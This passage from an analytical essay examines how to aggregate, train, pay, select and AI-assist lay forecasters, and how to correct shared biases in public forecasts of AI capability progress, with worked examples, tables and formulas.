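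Rothschild gave more weight to people who considered a narrower range of outcomes likely. Among his Mechanical Turk workers, students and university staff, this produced more accurate forecasts than the ordinary average. Weighting by the inverse of the variance, for example, would give someone with a standard deviation of 5 points four times as much weight as someone with a standard deviation of 10. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in some other studies. Someone may give a narrow range because they are well informed or because they simply extended last year's figure, so a survey on AI should test this method before relying on it.

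Prediction markets let people set the weight of their own forecasts by choosing how much to bet. In the second year of the Good Judgment Project, Satopää and colleagues found that markets improved accuracy more than any statistical method that didn't use past results. However, a market needs a trading platform and people willing to keep trading, which is a lot to ask of respondents who signed up for a half-hour survey.

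### The surprisingly popular answer

All these methods work poorly when most people are wrong and only a minority knows why. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method that can find the minority's answer without past results. Its main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city.

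The method has three steps:

1. Ask everyone for their own answer.
2. Ask everyone what percentage of respondents will give each answer.
3. Choose the answer that is more common than people predicted on average.

Suppose 65 out of 100 people say yes and predict, on average, that 85% of people will say yes. The other 35 say no, but they expect many people to wrongly say yes, and their average prediction is 70%. Across all 100 people, the average prediction is about 80% yes and 20% no. Since 35% actually say no, more than the predicted 20%, "no" is the surprisingly popular answer and is chosen even though most people said yes.

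Asking people how confident they are often doesn't help. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, those who wrongly say yes can be just as sure as those who correctly say no. But people who know the capital is Harrisburg can also predict that others will get the question wrong, while most people who say yes expect little disagreement.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items. Three groups answered questions about the 50 state capitals, and Mechanical Turk workers answered 80 general knowledge questions. Dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were benign or malignant, and art professionals and laypeople estimated the prices of 90 works of art. Overall, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which people also stated their confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

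The method reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge questions. On 81% of the general knowledge questions, the Mechanical Turk workers predicted, on average, that between 40% and 60% of people would give a particular answer. When predictions are this close to 50%, an answer needs nearly half of the votes to be surprisingly popular, so the method seldom overturns the majority. Many workers may have found it hard to predict other people's answers, which would also be a problem in a public survey about AI.

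The art prices resemble AI forecasts more closely. Most people give a low estimate for any work they don't recognise, because everyone knows that few works sell for more than $30,000. When a work was worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but the majority vote did so only 10% of the time. Voting counted the professionals' shared belief that expensive art is rare once for each person. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by accepting a high price even when only about 25% of people voted for it. Members of the public may share a belief that large AI advances are rare, and voting would repeat that belief in the same way.

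However, every item in these tests already had an answer when people responded, so the results don't show how well the method predicts future events. On a question about next year, even the best-informed minority may not know what will happen. Prelec and colleagues suggest asking which outcome is more likely given current evidence, a question the method might work for. The result would still be only a yes or a no, and a calibrated forecast needs a probability.

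The method can also fail if the minority is mistaken. Suppose 30% of respondents expect AI to pass a test this year because they have seen an exaggerated advert, and people predict on average that only 15% will say so. The method then picks "yes" because it is surprisingly popular, although nobody knows anything useful about the test. Prelec and colleagues prove that the method finds the best answer under assumptions about what people know and how they predict each other's votes, but this group doesn't meet those assumptions.

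Some surveys already collect part of the necessary data. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts to forecast both when computer systems would have subjective experience and how their peers would answer. LEAP's scenario question asked people how the panel would vote in 2030, but not which scenario they considered most likely. Adding that second question would let researchers compare the majority's answer with the surprisingly popular one, and score both after the 2030 vote.

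## Training, payment and selection of respondents

Besides combining forecasts, organisers can try to get better answers by training respondents, paying them for accuracy, choosing people who forecast well or giving them an AI assistant. Each method can make individuals more accurate, but most do little to correct an error that nearly everyone shares.

### A 45-minute course

The Good Judgment Project tested training in a forecasting tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, when volunteers gave probabilities for 199 geopolitical outcomes. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to probability training, scenario training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes, and volunteers could return to the material during the year.

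Probability training taught people to start with a base rate. To forecast whether a government will fall within three months, for example, they might look up how often similar governments have fallen in that time. They also learned to average estimates from polls, models and expert panels, to extend past trends when the answer was a number, and to watch for overconfidence and one-sided searches for evidence. Scenario training also helped, but less than probability training. It taught people to imagine more possible futures and to check that their probabilities didn't add up to more than 100%.

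Mellers and colleagues use the original version of the Brier score, which gives twice the usual value on yes/no questions. The table shows their figures for volunteers who worked alone, halved to match the usual scale. The columns show when people made the forecast, counting from the day a question opened.

| Volunteers | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, no training | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.155 |
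| Year 1, probability training | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.145 |
| Year 2, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Year 2, probability training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |

Forty-five minutes of training improved scores by 0.01 to 0.02. That is a good result for so little time, though forecasting in the last week instead of the first improved scores by 0.055 to 0.10. Trained volunteers were better calibrated than untrained volunteers and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. They were still overconfident, but less so.

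The project repeated the experiment in each of the tournament's four years, and training always improved the average score of people working alone, by 6% to 12%. Trained volunteers scored better at the start of each year and still did at the end. In the fourth year, they marked which of the taught principles they had used for each forecast. Using base rates was linked to greater accuracy, but using a lesson on political analysis, added in the third year, was not. People chose which principles to use, so this is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison. Barker, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Training Survey*, have since asked people to predict how much different training modules improve accuracy, as part of a study that could show which lessons help.

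*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later paper in the same journal, re-examines the original conclusions because of what its subtitle calls "uncontrolled method variance". People who forecast equally well can get different scores because of how they take part, for example which questions they answer and when. Mellers and colleagues had accounted for some of these differences. They compared scores within each question and found that training still helped after adjusting for when people first answered and how often they updated. More frequent updating explained only a small part of the gain in the first year.

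These volunteers were very different from the people who answer a public survey. They needed a university degree to enter and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. Almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, and 83% were men. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* describes participants as above average in intelligence and political knowledge. They answered an average of 48 questions in the first year and 65 in the second, so they had many chances to use what they had learned. Respondents who find percentages difficult might gain more from the same course, or might not understand it.

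The trained volunteers' early lead suggests that people don't need months of practice to benefit from training, which is encouraging for one-off surveys. But LEAP's public respondents spend a median of 29 minutes on a survey, and a 45-minute course would more than double that time. At LEAP's rate of about $13.70 an hour, the course would cost roughly $10 per person, or $14,000 for 1,400 people.

Base rates can also mislead. One question was whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill at least one civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and lowered their forecasts as the months passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, so the question resolved as yes. Trained teams did worse on this question than untrained individuals, with Brier scores of 0.72 and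 0.66 (again halved). One surprise is weak evidence against four years of improvement, but training that makes people more confident that nothing unusual will happen could reduce accuracy on questions about AI, where unlikely results have occurred several times.

### Practising calibration

Calibration training gives people many questions with known answers and shows them how their confidence compares with their accuracy. In a typical exercise, they say which of two cities has the larger population and how sure they are. Someone who is right on only 70% of the questions they answered with 90% confidence can learn to claim 90% confidence less often. A score or a chart of confidence against accuracy makes this pattern visible, whereas people told only whether each answer was right have to find it for themselves.

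Calibration practice is useful to a survey on AI only if the skill transfers to new subjects, and some evidence suggests it does. In one experiment, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. A comparison of similar students suggested that the more demanding version of a general calibration training, which took less than 30 minutes, modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. Football results arrive every week, though, so the students could keep learning after the training ended.

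Calibration training mainly teaches people how sure to be, even if the skill transfers fully to questions about AI. Respondents may learn to give wider ranges, but this will not correct a median that is too low.

### Paying for accuracy

Organisers can reward honest forecasts by basing payment on a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, under which respondents earn the most on average by stating the probability they believe. For example, a respondent might receive $10 minus $10 times their Brier score on one question. The table shows the expected earnings of someone who believes that an AI milestone has a 20% chance of being reached.

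| Stated probability | Payment if it happens | Payment if it doesn't | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.00 | $10.00 | $8.00 |
| 10% | $1.90 | $9.90 | $8.30 |
| 20% | $3.60 | $9.60 | $8.40 |
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |

Respondents earn the most on average by reporting what they believe, but the advantage is small. Stating 10% when they believe 20% costs them an average of 10 cents, which is unlikely to make anyone think harder. A cautious respondent might also say 50% to guarantee a payment of $7.50. Organisers can reduce this second problem by paying in chances to win a fixed prize, so that a better score gives a better chance and every answer carries some risk.

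The payment can't encourage honesty in people who don't understand how it works. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had participants read an explanation of the scoring with an example, then pass a one-question quiz before continuing. For a general survey, it may be enough to tell people that they will earn the most on average by saying what they really think.

Prizes for the best score are easier to explain, but they reward extreme answers. Suppose 100 people all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and the one with the best score wins $100, with ties broken at random. If everyone says 70%, each has a 1% chance of winning. If one person says 100% instead, they have a 70% chance of winning outright, although their answer has a worse expected Brier score. Adding questions weakens this incentive, because someone who gives extreme answers has to be lucky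 on many of them to come first.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for top performers could encourage more extreme forecasts in LEAP. Schoenegger and colleagues tried to limit this problem by drawing the winners of three $100 prizes at random from the top 10 forecasters. This reduces the incentive to make extreme forecasts but doesn't remove it, because people still need an unusually good score to enter the draw.

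Rewarding accuracy is also difficult because many AI questions take years to resolve. LEAP includes questions about 2030 and 2040, and a small payment for accuracy in 2030 gives people little reason to work hard on a survey in 2026. Members of online panels may also have left by then. The Good Judgment Project avoided both problems by paying people for taking part, whatever their accuracy, with $150 in the first year and $250 in the second. It also published leaderboards. Its volunteers worked hard, but they had signed up because forecasting interested them, which is less likely to be true of people who do surveys for a living.

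### Paying people to predict each other

If the result won't be known for years, organisers can score respondents immediately by comparing their answers with other people's. For example, they could ask the public to predict the experts' median forecast and pay more to those who come closer. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing several methods of this kind. Murphy and colleagues say that LEAP's first three surveys didn't use these methods to resolve questions, but that later ones might.

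Paying people to predict the forecasts of a well-informed group is meant to make them look for the evidence that the group has. This works only as far as the group is right. On FrontierMath, the experts' median forecast for the end of 2025 was 31%, and the result was 41%. If LEAP had paid people for predicting the experts, someone who said 31% would have earned the maximum, and someone who correctly expected 41% would have lost money for saying so. People who could have revealed a bias shared by the group would therefore lose money under this scheme.

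Asking people to predict how the rest of the public will answer is riskier still. They may not know what others will say and so choose an obvious number, such as the latest score shown in the question. If everyone does this, they all get paid, and the organisers learn nothing about the future.

Organisers can avoid some of this by asking respondents for both their own forecast and a prediction of other people's answers, and paying only for the prediction. This removes any financial reason for respondents to change their own forecast, but also any financial reason to think carefully about it. Organisers can also use these predictions to find good forecasters. In *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters* (2024), participants made a forecast, predicted what the average forecaster and superforecasters would say, and could then revise their own answer.

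### Finding good forecasters

People who forecast well in one year tend to forecast well in the next. In the second year of the tournament, Mellers and colleagues put the top 2% from the first year into separate teams and called them superforecasters. They beat every other group, whereas their results should have fallen back towards the average if they had only been lucky. In the first week of a question, their Brier score was 0.125 (halved as before), compared with 0.20 for ordinary teams whose members had received probability training. Selection doesn't explain the whole difference, because superforecasters also worked with each other and made 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 in regular teams.

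Survey organizers can't track people's forecasts for a year before choosing respondents. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* offers a one-hour alternative that combines reasoning tests with real forecasting questions. Test scores explained 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events. Sensitivity to base rates and the ability to update on evidence predicted accuracy even among people with similar general intelligence. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters.

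A third of superforecasters scored at or below the 75th percentile on the test, so an organiser who kept only the top quarter of scorers would lose them. A blog post about the test, *the forecasting proficiency test*, notes that it is better at identifying the worst forecasters. That may be more useful for a public survey.

Much shorter tests are less reliable. Schoenegger and colleagues asked people to estimate the probability of three events, such as a rise in the price of petrol, and to predict the average answer. They then split people into a better and a worse half. Among those without a strong AI assistant, the better half made only slightly smaller errors on the main questions, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

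The question format also affects how well a short test measures skill. Zhu and colleagues gave people sets of six questions and measured how consistently the questions in each set ranked the respondents, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The sets scored between 0.54 and 0.76 with quantile questions, but between 0.06 and 0.56 when people divided probability among ranges, so some sets hardly measured skill in the second format.

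The simplest selection method is to remove people who aren't trying. Murphy and colleagues excluded anyone who both averaged less than 15 minutes per survey and wrote fewer than 10 words per explanation. This removed 35 members of the public, or 2.5%. The sample already consisted mostly of engaged survey-takers, so an ordinary online panel would probably lose more.

### Accurate people can share the same bias

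LEAP provides a direct check on whether selecting respondents by past accuracy would change the public's forecasts of AI. Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores from earlier studies for some members of the public. For each question, they calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the same people's AI forecasts. A correlation of zero would mean that accurate and inaccurate people gave similar forecasts.

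The correlations were all weak, between −0.2 and 0.27, and people with better records did not consistently expect faster or slower progress. They expected less progress in drug discovery, mathematics (the Millennium Prize Problems), driverless cars and AI's use of electricity, but more investment in AI and more people using it for companionship.

These correlations are too small for selection to move the forecasts far. Even with a correlation of 0.27, keeping only the most accurate fifth of respondents would shift the average forecast by about 0.4 standard deviations, assuming normal distributions. On the question with that correlation, the shift would lower the forecast.

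Selection can still reduce errors that differ between people. Suppose the public's average forecast for a test is 27%, and the result is 41%. The best forecasters may make fewer wild guesses, so their answers might range from 20% to 35% while everyone else's range from 5% to 80%. If both groups average 27%, selecting the best forecasters produces more agreement without bringing the average closer to 41%. The survey would then look more reliable but have the same bias.

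Superforecasters are an extreme case of selection for accuracy, and they also expected too little progress on FrontierMath and gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal. They developed their skill mostly on geopolitical questions, where starting from the status quo is often wise. The LEAP comparison shows whether people with different track records disagree about AI, but most of the outcomes that would show who is right are years away. Its respondents had also stuck with earlier research projects, so they probably differ less in skill than the general public does.

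### Forecasting with an AI assistant

An AI assistant could move a whole group's forecasts, because everyone can get the same advice. In November 2023, Schoenegger and colleagues recruited people on Prolific to forecast six numbers for the end of December, including an exchange rate, the number of commercial flights and the number of AI papers posted on a preprint site. After exclusions, 991 people remained. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three chatbots and required them to use it at least once.

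Two of the chatbots ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best models. One had instructions to reason like a superforecaster, and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group's chatbot ran on a much weaker model and had instructions not to give forecasts. The table shows average errors, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors. Many people seem to have misunderstood a question about Bitcoin's computing power, perhaps confusing it with Bitcoin's price, so the table also shows the results without that question.

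| Chatbot | Individual error | Same, without Bitcoin | Error of the median forecast | Same, without Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Superforecaster instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Biased instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

People with either GPT-4 Turbo assistant made errors 24% to 28% smaller than the control group's. Without the Bitcoin question, the reductions were 41% for the superforecaster version and 29% for the biased one, but these figures are less reliable because the researchers decided to drop that question after seeing the data. The assistants helped better and worse forecasters about equally.

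The experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot. If the control chatbot distracted people or gave them bad information, the comparison overstates how much the other chatbots helped, though Schoenegger and colleagues think this is unlikely. The control chatbot was also weaker and didn't give forecasts, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the study doesn't isolate the reason for the gain.

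Surprisingly, a deliberately biased assistant also helped. When the researchers asked it directly for the number of AI papers, its answer was more than four times too high, yet people who used it made smaller errors on that question than the control group. Perhaps even a bad assistant gives people roughly the right order of magnitude when they would otherwise have no idea. LEAP's respondents might gain less because they usually see the latest value next to the question.

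The biased assistant made individuals more accurate but almost doubled the error of the group's median forecast (last column of the table). *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites a similar finding by Fügener and colleagues that AI advice can improve individual accuracy while harming the wisdom of the crowd.

People can give advice a lot of weight when they revise their forecasts. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts, saw advice from an AI or a human expert, and revised their answers. They moved roughly 40% to 65% of the way towards the advice, depending on its source and how the researchers calculated the weight.

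An assistant reduces a bias that respondents share only if it has less of that bias than they do. Suppose respondents' guesses are 10 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and everyone moves halfway towards an assistant's answer that is 16 points too low. The spread between people halves, so a typical individual error falls from about 22 points to 16, but the group's average is now 13 points too low. An assistant that was only 4 points too low would have improved both, leaving the average 7 points too low.

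*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) includes the comparison that the 2024 experiment lacked. Its 78 participants worked in teams of three. Twelve teams had no AI, and 14 used one of four language models, ranging from small open models to Gemini 3 Pro. The paper concludes that the people's abilities mattered and the models' benchmark results didn't. But with only three or four teams per model, the study could easily have missed a real difference between models.

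The value of human help may also be temporary. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess, where people could improve on computers' play for about a decade before the computers became much stronger. The best AI systems now probably match superforecasters on ForecastBench, so an organiser who only wants accuracy might do better to ask the AI directly. An organiser who wants to know what the public believes should collect people's forecasts before giving them an AI assistant, because their later answers will partly reflect the assistant's.

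## Applying these corrections to forecasts of AI capability

The best-tested corrections come from subjects where forecasts resolve often and mostly independently, such as an election in one country and a company's share price in another. Few AI questions have resolved, and one new model can resolve many of them at once. Researchers therefore have trouble telling whether forecasters are consistently biased or were surprised once, which they need to know before correcting the forecasts.

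### How much a year of AI results can show

Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in AI Digest's survey are correlated, perhaps because all five reflect the same underlying capability. If a new model is unexpectedly good at mathematics, it will probably also be unexpectedly good at programming and using a computer, so forecasts for all three will be too low.

Suppose the errors on n questions each have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. (Here ρ compares two questions, not two people.) The variance of the average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With m unrelated questions it would be σ²/m, so the n questions carry as much information as

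effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

unrelated ones. Twelve questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 12/6.5, or about 1.8.

| Correlation between errors | What 12 questions are worth | Limit with unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Ignoring the correlation can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a group's forecasts were 12 points too low on average across the twelve questions, σ is 20 points and ρ is 0.5. The standard deviation among the twelve errors will be only about 14 points, because they share part of their variation. A researcher who treats the errors as independent will calculate a standard error of 4 points and conclude that the group is clearly biased. The correct standard error is about 15 points, so the shortfall could easily be due to chance in a single year.

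One year of results isn't enough to estimate ρ, because an error shared by every question looks exactly like a constant bias. Spreading the questions over several years helps. If ρ is 0.5 within each year, four questions in each of three unrelated years provide as much information as 4.8 independent questions, compared with 1.8 for twelve questions in one year. But the years may not be unrelated, because a single acceleration in AI progress could last for several of them.

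Forecasters can also share an error because they misjudge the same input. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared XPT forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates of how fast spending on AI training would grow. Superforecasters expected 6.4% to 11% a year and experts 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. Even at the top of the superforecasters' range, spending would grow 1.7-fold in five years, compared with 4.3-fold at the bottom of Epoch AI's. Anyone who relied on the lower growth rates would probably have underestimated progress on every benchmark.

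Formal models of AI timelines had a similar problem. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a check which found that two influential models, one by Ajeya Cotra and one by Tom Davidson, underestimated the annual growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). When several forecasts from such a model are wrong, they are largely wrong for the same reason.

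### Moving every forecast upward

If the public keeps expecting too little progress, the simplest correction is to raise all its forecasts. For FrontierMath at the end of 2025, the public predicted 27% and the result was 41%. Converted to odds, the result was 1.88 times the forecast. The table shows AI Digest's median forecasts for the same date with their odds multiplied by 1.88. Multiplying the odds keeps every forecast below 100%, which adding 14 percentage points would not.

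| Benchmark | AI Digest median | After the shift | Result | Miss before | Miss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 56% | 40.7% | 1 point | 15 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 93% | 80.9% | 7 points | 12 points |
| OSWorld | 60% | 74% | 72.6% | 13 points | 1 point |
| Cybench | 62% | 75% | 82% | 20 points | 7 points |

The shift improves two forecasts and worsens two, and the average miss falls only from 10.1 points to 8.8. It worsens the forecast for FrontierMath most, even though it was derived from that test, because AI Digest's respondents knew more about AI than the public and hadn't made the public's mistake. A correction therefore needs to come from the same kind of respondents as the forecasts. Raising the forecasts of AI company leaders would also be a mistake, since Todd finds that those forecasts were mostly slightly too optimistic already.

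Underestimation may well persist, because it has continued after people had reason to correct it. In December 2024, two years after the XPT, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although validation could take years. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters had given this only a 5% chance that summer. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted the longest 50% time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year, and by early March it considered the forecast clearly too conservative.

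The likely causes are also lasting habits. People projected exponential growth as a straight line in the 1970s and still did so in 2020. If those habits explain the errors in AI forecasts, the errors should continue for as long as AI capabilities grow exponentially.

However, these examples make the error look more regular than it is, because only forecasts that are too low can fail before their deadlines. Unresolved results are also easy to misjudge. Planned Obsolescence had concluded that another prediction, that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top maths journal, was wrong, but on a second look found the evidence more ambiguous.

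The rival explanation is that a single acceleration, which began around 2024, surprised forecasters. Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and his later forecasts were more accurate. If the public learns too, a correction based on its 2025 errors will make its later forecasts too high.

Older forecasts also suggest that forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. In 2016, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that, overall, they had been "just right". This result doesn't show how well the public would have done, but it makes a universal tendency to underestimate AI less likely. The SWE-bench Verified forecast shows that people can overestimate AI even in a year of rapid progress, though Epoch AI doesn't think forecasters should change much in response to that one miss.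 The XPT's overestimates of climate technology are weaker evidence, since they show only that people don't underestimate every technology.

AI may also progress more slowly in real work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI uses AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. An upward correction that improved benchmark forecasts could therefore make forecasts of AI's usefulness less accurate. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) notes a related gap in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for 2026, whose technical predictions mostly came true while most of its political and cultural ones didn't.

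A period with a constant rate of progress would help decide between the two explanations. If forecasts with fixed deadlines are still too low after several such years, one acceleration can't be the cause. If they become accurate, the shift was never a lasting correction. Progress may not stay steady enough for this test, though. METR (2025) reports a survey in which the median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

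Until then, a researcher can correct part of the past error. Suppose they start by assuming that lasting biases average zero across groups, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Under normal distributions, the best estimate of the bias keeps a share of the observed shortfall equal to

10² / (10² + 20²/m),

where m is the effective number of questions and 20 is σ, as before. For the 12-point shortfall, treating the twelve questions as unrelated gives a share of 75% and a correction of 9 points. With the effective number of 1.8, the share is 32% and the correction is about 4 points. The starting assumption is a judgement, but it forces the researcher to say how large a bias they consider plausible.

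### A full procedure for one question

Suppose respondents are forecasting the longest 80% time horizon twelve months from now. The record was 30 minutes eighteen months ago, 1 hour eleven months ago and 2 hours five months ago, and it is now 4 hours, so the last three doublings took seven, six and five months. At the average doubling time of six months, the record would double twice in a year, so the trend forecast is 16 hours. These numbers are invented, but the procedure could work for any quantity that has been growing exponentially.

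| Step | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Show several past values and the time each doubling took | 30 minutes, 1, 2 and 4 hours; 7, 6 and 5 months | Tested only on other subjects, mainly epidemics |
| 2. Ask for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles | One person answers 6, 10 and 15 hours | Tested only on other subjects, such as exchange rates |
| 3. Return incoherent answers to the respondent | Another answers 15, 10 and 6 hours | Untested |
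| 4. Take the median of each quantile | 6, 9 and 13.5 hours | For lay respondents, tested only on other subjects |
| 5. Average the middle forecast with the trend, at equal weight | 12 hours | Untested |
| 6. Widen the interval | 6.5 to 22 hours | Untested |
| 7. Score on outcomes not used to choose the weight or width | Next year's result | Tested only on other subjects, mainly geopolitics |

No study has properly tested any of these steps on lay forecasts of AI. LEAP, for example, uses quantiles for AI questions, but its first surveys didn't compare them with another format. Evidence from other fields gives reasons to try each step but can't show that the whole procedure works.

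In the third step, the questionnaire can flag quantiles in the wrong order and any forecast below the current record of 4 hours, since a record can't fall. A respondent who enters 540 may mean minutes rather than hours, so the questionnaire should show the answer as "about three weeks of non-stop work" and ask for confirmation. It shouldn't reject high forecasts just because they are unusual, since that would impose the organisers' view of what is possible.

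The fifth step averages the logarithms of 9 and 16 hours, which gives 12 hours. Equal weight is only a simple default. Giving the trend a quarter of the weight would produce 10.4 hours, and giving it three quarters would produce 13.9. For FrontierMath in 2025, an equal average of the public's forecast and a straight-line trend would have been 30.5%, which is closer to the result than the public's forecast but further from it than the trend alone. This is a single calculation made with the answer known, so it is weak evidence about the right weight.

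Averaging can also count the trend twice, because respondents have already seen the doubling times. Those who forecast 9 hours may have considered the trend and decided that it would slow, in which case averaging their forecast with the trend forecast of 16 hours overrides about half of that judgement. The organisers should publish the lay forecast and the trend forecast as well as the average, so that readers can see whether the judgement was worth keeping.

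The sixth step multiplies the width of the interval by 1.5 on a logarithmic scale. Rothschild's respondents would have needed to widen their 80% ranges by roughly this factor to be calibrated, assuming the ranges were centred correctly. Some of their misses probably came from poorly centred ranges instead, so 1.5 may be too much for a forecast whose centre the organisers have already moved.

On the other hand, AI progress may be harder to predict than the quantities in Rothschild's study. As Zvi notes in *Quickly, There's No Time*, small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen. If the latest doubling time of five months continued, the record in the example would reach 21 hours in a year. If each doubling instead took a month less than the one before, it would reach 64 hours within ten months. That pattern can't last, since the doubling after that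 would take no time, but three doublings aren't enough to rule out some acceleration.

The last step is to compare the original lay forecast with the corrected one under three possible outcomes. The table shows each forecast's total quantile loss, measured in doublings, where lower is better.

| Outcome | Original: 6, 9 and 13.5 hours | Corrected: 6.5, 12 and 22 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 0.47 | 0.83 |
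| 16 hours | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 30 hours | 2.31 | 1.54 |

The correction helps if progress is fast and hurts if it slows, so one good result can't show that the weight and width are right. The organisers should choose both before the question closes and test them on questions from later years. Holding back random questions from the same year isn't enough, because one unexpectedly strong model could affect both the fitting and test questions.

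### What lay forecasts add to AI forecasts

An organiser could also skip the survey and ask an AI forecasting system. These systems have probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that in September 2026 two of them took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to humans and AI.

Some of this accuracy depends on human forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* cites a finding by the benchmark's team that GPT-4.5 mostly copied the market forecasts in its prompt. Its answers correlated with them at 0.994, and 26 of 122 were identical. Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they had received. By 11 August 2026, 442 entrants had scored worse than those prices, and none had reliably beaten them once Dominus allowed for the number of entrants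 tested. Many survey questions about AI have no market price to copy. However, market prices come from traders and forecasting enthusiasts, so the dependence on humans doesn't show that a random sample of the public would add anything.

Combining a forecast with a less accurate one can still improve it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the market consensus on questions from heavily traded prediction markets, but the two combined were more accurate than the consensus alone. The market and AI forecasts seem to draw on different information, and the same may be true of forecasts from *ForecastBench*'s public respondents and AI systems.

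Whether lay forecasts can improve an AI system's forecasts depends on how similar their errors are. If the better forecast has a typical error of A and the worse one a typical error of B, giving the worse one some weight helps only if the correlation between their errors is below A/B. For example, if the public's typical error is twice the AI system's, the correlation has to be below 0.5. A shared bias counts towards this correlation, and Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts disagree that their methods are the problem, but averaging can't remove the error if the public makes it too.

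AI systems have a weaker record on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before his article, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Researchers he spoke to thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess whether they were better or worse than the average smart human. The institute is working on a new test. Many policy questions are conditional, so AI systems' success on ordinary questions isn't yet a reason to stop asking people for forecasts.

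Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead policymakers. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and governments limit AI training in 80% of the fast cases but only 20% of the slow ones. Without a limit, the longest time horizon would reach 40 hours in the fast case and 10 hours in the slow one. A limit would halve both figures. The correct conditional forecasts are then 17 hours with a limit and 16 hours without one. The limit seems to speed up AI slightly, even though it halves the time horizon, because the forecasts also reflect governments' tendency to limit training when progress is fast.

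To find the effect of a policy, a forecaster has to compare cases that are alike apart from the policy. The institute is testing whether AI systems can do this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. They can't replay the real world, so a good result would be only indirect evidence about forecasts of AI policy.

Long-range accuracy is also unproven. ForecastBench has questions up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment points out that those resolved so far are mostly short-range. All of them have been yes/no questions, although the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026. Small errors over a year can become large over a decade. If one forecaster expects a doubling every five months and another every six, their forecasts differ by a factor of 1.3 after one year, 4 after five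 years and 16 after ten.

Sarma and colleagues warn that a person who is well calibrated on precise, short-range questions may be badly calibrated on vague, long-range ones. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would reach human level, which found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts' predictions and from predictions that had already failed. This weakens the case for assuming that experts or AI systems will do better than the public on long-range questions, though it isn't a reason to trust the public on them.

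### Outcomes without precedent

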